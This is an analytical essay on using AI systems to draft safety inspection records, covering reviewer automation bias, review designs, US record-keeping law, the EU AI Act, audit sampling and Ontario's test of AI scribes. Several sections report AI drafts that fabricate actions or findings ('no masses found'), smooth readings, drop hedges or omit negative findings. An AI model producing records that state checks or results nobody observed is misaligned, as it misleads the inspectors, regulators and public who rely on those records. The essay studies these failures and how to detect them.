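Experience helped, but the best group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. An operator that first uses a drafting system on its easiest jobs could develop the same misplaced trust.

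People can do just as badly when reviewing written drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the drafts and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed an average of two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

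The study was small and had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it doesn't show whether the AI made the messages worse. The high share of faulty drafts may have made errors easier to catch than in real work, because people tend to miss more errors when they are rare.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the radiologists and the primary care doctors were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise isn't enough to prevent automation bias.

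How reviewers understand their task may matter more. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists proofread reports with planted errors. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. These radiologists were looking for errors, while the primary care doctors were trying to answer their patients. A technician who wants to close a job and go home is more like the primary care doctors.

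How well review works probably also depends on the kind of error. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes nonsense of the sentence around it, whereas language models write sentences that make sense even when the facts are wrong, so reviewers have fewer signs of an error.

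The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. If a drafting system lets reviewers approve a record with one click but requires four to open the recording, they are therefore likely to approve many records without checking them against the recording.

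### What reviewers change, and what they never see

When people do edit AI drafts, their reasons show where the drafts fall short. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who used a commercial scribe. Some had corrected notes that attributed one person's words or history to another, including a note that recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Others restored hedges where the scribe had turned "possibly" into a definite diagnosis.

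They also added negative findings that the scribe had left out, such as symptoms the patient had denied. Negative findings are just as important in maintenance, because if the draft drops "no leak at the packing", the next inspector can't tell whether anyone checked for a leak.

Several clinicians had changed how they spoke, describing aloud what they could see, such as a rash on the right arm, or summarising the visit at the end. Inspectors could adopt both habits with almost no extra effort, and a closing summary would give the system a second chance to catch a misheard number.

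But some edits served other purposes. Clinicians added detail to support billing, and for legal protection, one had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out. An operator therefore can't treat the number of edits as the number of errors, and few edits may mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them.

Some drafts may not be reviewed at all. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports on an October survey by Tradesafe, a seller of safety products. Only 23% of the safety professionals surveyed said that AI-generated safety documents received an independent review. Of the workers surveyed, 36% had seen such documents with faults like missing steps or outdated requirements.

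Tradesafe has a commercial interest in concern about safety, and its survey covered policies and procedures, not inspection records. Even without an independent review, the person who requested the document may still have read it. However, EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* describes an official case, an April 2026 warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration to Purolea Cosmetics Lab. The agency found that the company had used AI to create procedures and production records and had failed to review them for accuracy.

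### Four ways to organise a review

| Design | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filer enters key observations before seeing the draft | Omissions, smoothing, misheard numbers | Filer may forget the same finding twice |
| Second person reviews the draft | Errors the filer overlooks or prefers to ignore | Reviewer wasn't there and may have little evidence |
| Seeded errors | Measuring how well reviewers check | Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
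| Draft shown beside the dictation, with changes marked | Fabrications, omissions, lost hedges | A wrong transcript looks right |

For the pipe, entering observations first could take less than a minute. The form would have fields for the reading at each point, any point the inspector couldn't reach, and anything unusual. The inspector would type "A 6.8, B blocked, moisture at flange", and software would compare this with the draft. These entries repeat what the inspector dictated, but they don't pass through the speech recogniser or the language model, so they can reveal a misheard number that every other software check would miss.

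It also makes the inspector commit to an answer before seeing the one in a fluent draft. This should reduce automation bias, but no published trial seems to have tested it on inspection records.

A second reviewer can be a safeguard. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms. These second readers could examine the mammograms themselves. A manager who receives only the draft can't check it against the original evidence, so a second signature may add very little.

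Seeded errors are known mistakes that the operator places in test drafts to measure how often reviewers catch them. This catch rate is very hard to obtain otherwise. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

An operator should include hard cases, such as omissions and smoothed readings, among the errors it plants in test drafts. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which one company's figure replaced another's, because the same number then appeared twice, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The software must block anyone from filing a draft with planted errors, or the test will create a false record.

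Software that shows the draft beside the dictation can use the evidence links to highlight each draft statement without a source and each dictated sentence that no entry uses. If "Couldn't get to point B" were missing from the draft, it would be highlighted in the dictation. Marking changed words would also show that "probably" had been removed. Lijo predicts that making output easier to verify reduces both the errors that get through and the total time, but has not tested this.

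I would combine the typed observations with the marked dictation for every safety-critical record and use seeded errors to test the review. I would have the second person check only the entries where a mistake would be most serious.

### How many errors remain

A simple estimate multiplies the shares of errors that each check misses:

errors left = errors in drafts × share missed by software × share missed by reviewer

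Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 100 errors, software misses 44% of them, and a reviewer then misses half of those. The formula gives 100 × 0.44 × 0.5 = 22 remaining errors. It assumes the reviewer is equally good at finding every kind of error, including those that software can't detect. The table uses invented catch rates to show what happens when this isn't true. The first reviewer has only the transcript, while the second also plays the recordings and looks at the photographs.

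| Type of error | In the drafts | After software | After reviewer with transcript | After reviewer with original evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft changes a value in the transcript | 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Draft omits a dictated finding | 30 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Speech or photograph misread | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 37 | 22 |

Each reviewer catches half of the errors that their evidence can reveal. The first removes only seven of the 44, because most of the rest are already in the transcript. If typed observations exposed 24 of the 30 misreadings, even the first reviewer would leave only 13 errors. The table excludes findings that nobody captured, which would add to the errors left.

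A better drafting system may not reduce the number of errors left after review, because people check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. Each draft has at most one serious error, which takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, but loses 600 minutes if missed. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft. If only 2% are faulty, it falls to about four minutes. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts contain an error after review, so the better system saves time without making the records more reliable.

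Misplaced trust is far worse in this model. If 10% of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes only 1% are, the reviewer spends less than a minute on each, and 8.5% of the drafts are still faulty after review.

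## What the law requires of a record, and how it applies to AI drafts

Some errors will get through every check, and the law determines who is responsible for them. Most US inspection rules are older than language models and place duties on the operator and the person who signs, whatever tool produced the text. A drafting system can't hold a reactor licence or a mechanic's certificate, so operators and signers can't transfer their duties to it.

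### The record rules in five industries

The table summarises the main US federal rules. The aircraft row covers privately operated aircraft, since airlines have additional rules.

| Industry | What the record must show | Who signs or is responsible | Retention | Cost of a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Inspector, type of observation, result, acceptability, action on deficiencies | Operator; the record must identify the inspector | As the rule or licence specifies, otherwise until the licence ends | Civil penalty; ban from nuclear work for deliberate misconduct |
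| Aircraft | Work done or extent of inspection, date | Certificate holder who approves the work | Often one year or until later work replaces it; some records stay with the aircraft | Loss of certificate, civil penalty |
| Gas transmission pipelines | Repairs, with date and place; results of inspections and tests | Operator | Pipe repairs: while the pipe is in service. Inspections: five years or until the next one, whichever is longer | Civil penalty; prison for a knowing and wilful violation |
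| Rail track | Date, place, defects, action taken | Inspector signs or certifies | At least a year | Civil penalty; prison for a knowing and wilful false entry |
| Bridges | Condition, findings, follow-up | State transport department, with a qualified team leader | In the bridge file, alongside earlier inspections | Prosecution for a knowing falsehood |

#### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) quality assurance rules, known as Appendix B, require the inspector to be someone other than the person who did the work. A separate rule, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR, section 50.9), requires information that an operator sends the NRC or has to keep to be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

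The rule doesn't mention knowledge or intent, so an operator can break it without anyone having lied. In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. NRC* (1978), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the company had made false statements under an older provision, without proof that it knew they were false. The court also accepted that an omission can count as a false statement. "Material" means roughly that the information could influence the regulator's judgement. A misspelt gauge maker's name would rarely be material, but an incorrect pipe wall thickness could be.

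Operators also have two working days to notify the NRC once they identify information with a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires them to report it. A plant that discovers its drafting system has smoothed hundreds of readings from safety-related pipes might have to notify the NRC even if no pipe has leaked. But this duty begins only when the operator recognises the problem, so an operator that never compares its records with the dictation may never have to send a notice, although its records would still be inaccurate.

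The NRC is rewriting many of its rules under a 2025 presidential order. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add an Appendix T, which applicants that meet certain conditions could use instead of Appendix B. These applicants would still have to prepare, review and approve documents and keep them as records. They could also match the strictness of their quality checks to each component's importance for safety, which might justify reviewing drafts about a reactor cooling pipe more closely than drafts about a storage tank.

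Appendix T has separate criteria for software that performs a safety function or that engineers use to analyse or verify designs. These criteria don't seem to apply to a system that only writes up inspections.

The proposal's summary of major changes doesn't include 50.9. The NRC's newer licensing framework has its own similar rule, according to eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*. Comments were due by August 31 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order, so the July proposal was not yet final and Appendix B still applied.

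#### Aircraft

eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* requires a maintenance entry to describe the work and give its completion date. If the work is satisfactory, the person approving it adds a signature and certificate number. The signature counts as approval for the aircraft's return to service only for the work performed. If an AI draft adds a job nobody did, the signer will appear to have approved that too.

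Some ordinary words have legal definitions. Nobody may describe a part as "overhauled" in a required entry unless someone has taken it apart, cleaned it, inspected it, made any necessary repairs, reassembled it and tested it. If a mechanic dictates "took the pump apart, cleaned it and put it back", a model drafting a concise, professional entry might write "pump overhauled". This would add an inspection and a test that the mechanic never mentioned. "Rebuilt" has an even stricter definition, because the part must meet the same tolerances and limits as a new one. An operator could block both words unless the source evidence covers every step.

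After most inspections that find an aircraft airworthy, the entry must also include a sentence in which the signer certifies this. Software could easily put that sentence in every draft, since the regulation supplies the wording, but it would be safer to add it only when the inspector selects it. If the aircraft isn't airworthy, the inspector must give the owner a signed and dated list of the defects. The owner, who has to pay for the repairs, may never learn of a defect missing from that list.

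#### Pipelines

On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The company's records described the pipe as seamless, but it had a lengthwise seam with defective welds. Federal accident investigators then urged PG&E to base its pressure limits on records that were "traceable, verifiable, and complete".

In 2012, the federal pipeline regulator explained what makes a record traceable, verifiable and complete. A traceable record is clearly linked to original information about the pipe. A verifiable record is confirmed by separate documents. A complete record has a signature, date or other mark showing that it is final. Federal regulations now apply this standard to important records of pipe materials and pressure limits, but not to every inspection note.

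A signed AI draft could be complete in this sense and still fail the other two tests. A record that describes a pipe as "seamless" is traceable only if it links to a source such as the manufacturer's certificate. A second record that a model copied from the first doesn't verify it, even if the wording differs. The provenance links that help a reviewer check a draft could therefore also help an operator meet this standard.

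#### Railways and bridges

Under 49 CFR 213.241, track inspectors must prepare and certify their records on the day of the inspection. An AI drafting system that queues records for approval the next morning could miss this deadline. If the railway keeps electronic records, the system must uniquely identify each author and prevent changes to finished records. It must store any amendment separately from the original, with the name of whoever made it. An AI agent that cleaned up records by overwriting a wrong measurement would break this rule even if its correction was right.

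Federal bridge rules generally require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge during an inspection, so an AI system that drafts records from photographs can't replace one. States must notify the Federal Highway Administration within 24 hours of certain critical findings, such as damage that closes a bridge. If staff rely on the AI draft to decide which findings are critical, a draft that changes "severe" to "moderate" could delay that notification.

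### Errors and knowing falsehoods

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forbids anyone to make an intentionally false statement in a required record or knowingly omit a material fact from one (eCFR, *General Requirements*). It also forbids causing someone else to do either, and the rule applies to electronic documents. Older guides cite 14 CFR 43.12 as the ban on false aircraft maintenance entries, but that section is now empty because the FAA moved its contents to another part of the regulations in November 2025.

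FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) lists three elements of intentional falsification:

1. A statement is false.
2. It concerns a material fact.
3. The person who made it knew it was false.

Fraud also requires an intent to deceive and someone who acts on the statement. A mechanic who knowingly signs a false entry can therefore break the rule even if nobody acted on it.

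The FAA originally proposed to prohibit incorrect material statements even when the person didn't know they were wrong. Industry groups objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The agency narrowed the rule, so an unintentional error can now lead to action only against a certificate or other approval for which the error was material.

The industry groups' argument applies strongly to AI drafts. A mechanic who finds a fabricated test in a signed record should report it, because the same software may have invented tests in other records. But mechanics who expect to lose their certificates will be tempted to correct that one entry quietly.

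In *Cooper v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted that wilful disregard for the truth could satisfy the knowledge requirement for falsification. The court upheld a finding against a pilot who said he hadn't read a question on a medical form before answering it.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. Under the general US law on false statements to the federal government, which carries up to five years in prison, prosecutors have to prove that the person acted knowingly and wilfully.

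### Three faulty drafts

In the first hypothetical case, an AI draft includes a fabricated line, "gauge calibrated before use", and the inspector takes it for standard wording and signs the record. At a nuclear plant, the operator could be in breach of 10 CFR 50.9 if the calibration was material, even though everyone acted in good faith. In an aircraft record, the inspector's honest belief that the line was true would normally rule out intentional falsification, but the FAA could still act against an approval that depended on the line.

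The inspector's position is weaker if they knew that nobody had calibrated the gauge, because they would have to explain how they could read the line and not notice that it was false. If the drafting system highlighted statements without a source, this explanation would be harder to accept, but the mistake would also be less likely.

In the second case, a mechanic signs ten drafts in two minutes without reading them, and one describes a leak test that nobody did. The mechanic approved that entry, even if the AI wrote it. *Cooper* suggests that choosing not to read could count as wilful disregard. A court might not extend this to AI drafts, because the pilot in *Cooper* was answering a question about his own history, while the mechanic may have relied on software that had been right hundreds of times before. A log showing that each draft was open for 12 seconds would still be damaging evidence.

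The operator might share the blame with a careless mechanic, for example if its schedule allows only 12 seconds per record. Regulators can act against the operator for inaccurate records or poor quality controls without first proving that the mechanic lied.

The third draft changes "heavy pitting" to "minor corrosion". If the inspector misses the change, it is an error. If they notice it and sign anyway, they knowingly sign a record that understates what they saw. It is harder to prove that an adjective is false than that a number is, because "minor" may have no agreed limit. An operator can reduce this ambiguity by defining its severity grades, for example by pit depth.

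In all three cases, keeping the dictation could protect an honest signer by showing that the inspector said "heavy pitting" and the software changed it. A recording would also count against an inspector who had dictated "all fine" without looking.

### Does the EU AI Act cover drafting systems?

The EU AI Act (2024) places heavier duties, including risk management, event logs and human oversight, on systems it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category covers AI intended as a "safety component" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI used in power plants and gas pipelines could fall within this category. Aircraft and railways come mainly under separate product safety laws, and it is doubtful whether writing up a bridge inspection counts as operating road traffic.

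A system that only turns dictation into a record probably isn't a safety component under the Act. The Act's explanatory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it, such as water pressure monitoring. A drafting system's effect on safety is much less direct. However, the definition covers both components that perform a safety function and those that endanger people or property if they fail. One could argue that a drafting system fits the second part, since changing a reading from 6.8 mm to 7.8 mm can delay the next inspection until after the pipe leaks.

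A system in a high-risk category can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing decisions. Three of the exempt kinds of task resemble drafting.

| Exempt task | Version in an inspection | What would make the exemption doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Putting dictated readings into the right fields | The system also chooses the severity grade |
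| Improving finished human work | Correcting the grammar of the inspector's own report | The new wording removes "probably" |
| Preparing for an assessment | Transcribing and indexing dictation for an engineer | Software uses the draft to set the next inspection date |

The Act's explanatory text lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and filling in a form from dictation is very close to this. But a drafting system can influence a decision without anyone intending it to. A vendor might in good faith describe its product as a formatting tool, while its smoothed entries lead engineers to postpone repairs.

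A vendor that relies on an exemption must document its assessment. It would be sensible to include measured rates of omission and smoothing, because a description of the product's purpose can't show how much its errors affect decisions.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category.

### What regulators' AI guidance covers

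Most of the advice regulators have published on AI is about systems that control equipment or support engineering decisions. In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts issued joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications, including how much autonomy a system has and what happens if it fails. The FAA's 2024 roadmap is about assuring the safety of AI in aviation. EASA, the European aviation regulator, published guidance the same year on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them.

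Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies existing safety law to AI and expects employers to assess the risks of using it. An employer that uses AI to draft safety inspection records could reasonably include misread gauges and missing findings in that assessment.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings. If other software reads an AI-drafted record and automatically closes the repair job, the advice applies to the drafting system on an inspector's phone, even if it has no connection to the controls, because the model's wording helps determine whether anyone fixes the equipment.

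None of this guidance appears to set specific rules for AI-drafted inspection records, such as who must check them, whether readers must be told that AI drafted them, or how long the first draft must be kept. Operators therefore have to work from the general record rules. Two precedents from other fields suggest what more specific rules could look like.

### A drug factory that relied on AI

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan homeopathic drug maker that had failed to review its AI-written documents. It was the agency's fourth warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

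FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A master record sets out how to make a product, so it is closer to a blank inspection procedure than to a completed inspection record. The case therefore doesn't involve AI inventing test results.

The FDA cited the company's failure to review the documents as a violation of an existing rule on quality control, so it didn't need a new AI law. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear the output.

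Purolea had also distributed its drugs without validating its manufacturing process. When investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known this was required because its AI agent never mentioned it. Reading the AI's documents more carefully might not have revealed the omission, so the reviewer also needs to consult the regulation.

The case is a limited precedent. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company hadn't tested its finished products for microbes, so the FDA had ample reason to act apart from the use of AI. A warning letter also isn't a court judgment. An attorney interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the action doesn't mean the agency opposes AI. But the FDA's reasoning would apply easily to an operator whose quality staff already have a duty to approve inspection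 procedures.

### California's rules for police reports

Police reports are closer to inspection records, because an officer describes what happened and then signs. California's law on AI-drafted police reports took effect on January 1, 2026. AW Attorneys' *SB 524* explains that the law applies when AI automatically drafts a narrative from body or vehicle camera recordings or from an officer's dictation, not to every police use of AI.

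The law has several requirements that could work for inspections:

- The report must disclose that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- The agency must be able to identify who created the report and which recordings the AI used.

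The definitions in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* are precise enough to copy. The first draft is the initial document "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and the official report is the final version that the officer signs. Under these definitions, an inspection system would have to save its text before the filer makes any changes. Saving only the version that the filer sends to a reviewer would leave no record of the filer's own corrections.

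EFF, a digital rights group that supported the law, points out that keeping both versions lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts came from the officer and which from the computer. In an inspection dispute, the two versions could show whether "minor corrosion" was the software's wording or the filer's edit. This would help distinguish error from falsehood, because a filer who typed a milder description changed it deliberately, while one who left the software's wording alone may have missed the mistake.

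The first draft alone can't show whether the AI was faithful to its evidence. If the inspector dictates 6.8 mm but the first draft and the final record both have 7.8 mm, comparing them won't reveal the error. The operator also needs the recording, and a rule that only requires the operator to identify the recording may not prevent its deletion. An inspection version of the law should require operators to keep the source evidence for as long as they keep the record.

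Disclosure is useful because an engineer who knows that AI drafted a record can check an important reading against the dictation before relying on it. But a notice that is the same on every record, like any general disclaimer, doesn't show which statements to check. Marking individual statements as dictated, copied from an earlier record or worded by the model would show this, though it would take more work.

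## How regulators and auditors test records and drafting systems

Keeping the dictation is useful only if someone later compares it with the record. The operator's auditors or the regulator's inspectors can do this for a small share of records, often long after the job. They also need to know whether the drafting system is reliable, because one faulty system can put the same kind of error into thousands of records.

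### How auditors check records now

A thorough audit has five steps. In the pipe case, an auditor would pick the record as part of a sample, listen to the dictation, have someone measure point A again, ask the inspector what happened at point B, and compare the recorded thickness with the reading stored in the gauge. The last step is valuable because it uses data that the filer doesn't control.

US nuclear inspectors do most of this checking. Under the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), in force since July, they examine 30 to 35 routine and post-maintenance tests a year at most sites, plus a few other samples. They have 181 to 207 hours for this, or four to five hours per sample. They choose samples by risk instead of at random and focus on watching work in the field. After maintenance, they also walk around the work site, check that the test equipment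 was calibrated and had a suitable range, and ask staff about mistakes that a test might not reveal, such as wrongly tightened bolts.

The NRC's resident inspectors also read the control room logs several times a week. Following NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), they compare the logs with the plant conditions they have seen. They may join an operator's rounds to learn about undocumented defects.

Federal reviews of bridge inspection rely more on random samples. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Program (NBIP) Metrics* (2026), the Federal Highway Administration's guide for reviewing state programmes, calls for samples with a margin of error of 15% at 80% confidence, or 10% if the first sample is inconclusive. The usual formula gives the number of records for a state with many bridges:

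sample size = 1.28² × 0.25 ÷ margin²

The first sample contains about 18 records and the second about 41. Samples of this size can show whether most records follow the rules, but they will often miss rare errors. If 1% of records are wrong, a sample of 41 has a 66% chance of containing none of them.

The reviewers also interview inspection staff, and every year they visit a sample of bridges, even in the lightest form of review. For example, in a 2019 review in Summit County, Ohio, reviewers interviewed county staff, checked the bridge records, and visited nine bridges to see whether the recorded condition ratings were consistent with the official manuals (Stockman, 2019).

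The best demonstration of checking records against data the filer doesn't control dates from the early 1990s. After several cases of falsified records, nuclear plants compared their staff's logs with security computer records of who had entered which areas. About 30 sites had at least one discrepancy, according to the NRC's *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)*, sent to reactor operators in October 1993. The number is hard to interpret because some plants had more computer-controlled doors than others and some checked far more entries.

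The reasons for the discrepancies and other problems with the rounds are more useful. Some staff did their rounds much faster than managers expected, or did a careful first round and a casual second one. Some thought signing the log meant only that somebody had done the round, not necessarily the person signing. At one plant, nobody could reasonably have finished the rounds in the time allowed, partly because staff had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing.

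Access records can show that nobody entered a room, but not whether someone who entered looked at the pipe.

### Which checks still work on AI drafts

| Check | Effect of AI drafting |
|---|---|
| Tracing statements to evidence | Works if the operator kept the original recording and photographs |
| Inspecting the equipment again | Works for lasting conditions, such as wall thickness |
| Interviewing the filer | Works best before the filer rereads the record |
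| Comparing with independent data | Works unless the drafting system used the same data |
| Treating full, clear text as a sign of care | Much weaker |
| Treating similar wording as a sign of copying | Much weaker |

Writing a detailed record used to take effort, so an auditor could reasonably suspect short, careless records first. A drafting system can now turn "all ten valves fine" into ten tidy entries in seconds. An auditor who still picks records by their appearance may spend most of their time checking inspectors who did the work but wrote their own notes badly.

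Comparing the wording of records can mislead an auditor who is looking for copied readings. If the same model drafts every record at a plant, honest records of forty different pipes may share most of their phrases. Copied readings may also appear in new wording each month.

Auditors should compare numbers instead of sentences. Suppose a repeat measurement has a 40% chance of giving exactly the same tenth of a millimetre as the one before. If the readings at ten points vary independently, the chance that all ten match is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Identical readings at all ten points would be strong evidence of copying, even if the text differed.

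In an interview, the auditor should ask what the filer did before showing them the record, because a fluent record gives the filer an account to repeat. Good questions ask about details the draft is unlikely to include, such as what the inspector stood on to reach point A. The auditor can also ask what the filer thinks the signature covers, given the confusion in 1993. The filer may believe that signing an AI draft confirms the readings but not the wording around them.

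Sensor data can't independently verify a record if the drafting system used the same data to write it. For example, a system might fill in a pump pressure from the plant's sensors when the inspector never checked it. The auditor would still find that the record matches the sensor. The record should show which system supplied the number, so that the auditor knows to check it against a different source.

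### How many records an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor wants to show that fewer than 1% of records contain a serious error. If exactly 1% did, the chance of finding no serious errors in *n* randomly chosen records would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so an auditor who checks 299 randomly chosen records and finds no serious errors can conclude with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below 1%.

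Every error the auditor finds makes the required sample larger.

| Errors found | Records needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The auditor should choose the sampling plan in advance. An auditor who finds an error in the first 299 records and keeps adding records until the sample passes has more than a 5% chance of approving a bad system.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sampled records. An auditor who notices only half of them, perhaps because the recordings are missing and the transcripts are all that remain, can conclude only that the error rate is below about 2%.

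A much bigger problem is that most inspections find nothing abnormal. If 2% find something abnormal, a random sample of 299 records will include only about six such findings. To get 299, the auditor would need about 15,000 records. Tracing them at 20 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

A small random sample can therefore approve a dangerous system. Suppose a drafting system gets 10% of abnormal findings wrong but only 0.1% of normal ones:

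overall error rate = 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

The system misreports one defect in ten, but its overall error rate is below 1%, and a random sample of 299 records has a 41% chance of containing no errors.

### Test sets rich in defects

Building a test set with several hundred abnormal cases is much cheaper. An operator can reuse old jobs with known defects if the original evidence still exists, photograph test pieces with cracks of known size, and have inspectors dictate scripted findings beside running pumps. An engineer should write down the correct findings for each case before seeing any draft.

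The test set also needs normal cases, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by reporting a defect every time. The auditor should report the rates of missed defects and false alarms separately. The share of defects in the test set is artificial, so a combined rate would not show how often the system errs in real work.

An operator or vendor can spoil the test of a drafting system by choosing only quiet recordings and sharp photographs, which make the task too easy and can hide the system's faults. Nuclear inspectors watch for a similar problem, which NRC guidance calls unacceptable preconditioning, where someone adjusts equipment before a test in a way that produces a passing result and can hide the equipment's original condition.

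An official test of AI scribes in Ontario had too few cases and too little influence on the decision.

### Ontario's audit of AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which doctors and other health workers could buy AI scribes. As part of the selection, it gave all bidders the same two recordings of simulated conversations with patients. The bidders ran their systems on the recordings and sent in the notes, which medical professionals assessed. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) reports what the assessors found.

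| Problem in the notes | Vendors out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |

Every approved vendor's notes had at least one kind of error. Some notes included fabricated actions, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Another fabrication was the statement "no masses found", although the recordings did not mention masses. This closely resembles writing "no defects found" for a point that nobody inspected.

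The mental health figures imply that 23 of the 40 notes lacked important details, because 17 vendors failed at least once and six of them failed twice. But two recordings provide little evidence about any one vendor. A scribe that fabricates something in 30% of its notes has a 49% chance of producing two without fabrications, so the 11 vendors with no fabrications may not be much better than the other nine.

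These results had little effect on who was approved. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or about 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. Approved vendors averaged 12 points for accuracy. A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion at this stage. A vendor with no points for accuracy, security controls or bias controls could still have scored up to 437.

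The vendors also produced their notes without anyone watching. They had to declare that the notes were unedited, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a system makes a serious error in 30% of its attempts, three attempts will include at least one without such an error 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The audit describes this as a risk and doesn't accuse any vendor of doing it.

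Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario agreed to study whether future contracts could require this confirmation, and to consider live demonstrations. It also agreed to set minimum scores in future, but rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

Critics replied that the audit was out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk points out that the auditors tested 2024 systems and better ones have appeared since. He also says that every serious user expects a clinician to review the notes, and that the audit covers the purchasing process rather than current use.

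Falk is right that these figures shouldn't be used as error rates for scribes on sale today. But infrastructure operators can still learn from the purchasing process, because two recordings with a 4% weight would be a poor test of any generation of AI. Relying on clinicians to catch the errors is also risky, since primary care doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed most of the faulty drafts.

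An operator buying a drafting system could avoid most of these problems by running the test itself, on recordings the vendor has never heard, and rejecting any system that scores below a minimum on abnormal findings.

### Why repeatable answers can still be wrong

Vendors sometimes offer consistency as evidence of quality, because it is easy to measure without knowing the right answers. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Digital Building Logbook Implementation* (2025) illustrates the uses and limits of such a test. The researchers had GPT-4o read 16 building inspection reports 20 times each, or 320 runs in total. In each run, the model summarised the report, filled in fields such as foundation type and cracking severity, and gave the building a risk score from 1 to 10.

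The results varied little between runs. The answers on whether a building had corrosion, cracking or moisture never changed. For 14 of the 16 reports, the risk score had a standard deviation of 0.6 or less. The report with the least stable scores received between 3 and 6, although 17 of its 20 runs gave a 4.

Part of this stability came from the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each piece of text. The researchers set it to zero for the form fields, so the model would almost always produce its most likely answer. A system that changes 6.8 mm to 7.8 mm would then probably do so in all 20 runs.

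Repeated runs do provide a lower limit on the error rate when a question has a single right answer:

share of wrong answers ≥ 1 − share of the most common answer

Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, because if only 17 of 20 runs agree, at least 15% of the answers must be wrong. Agreement proves very little, since 20 matching answers could be all right or all wrong.

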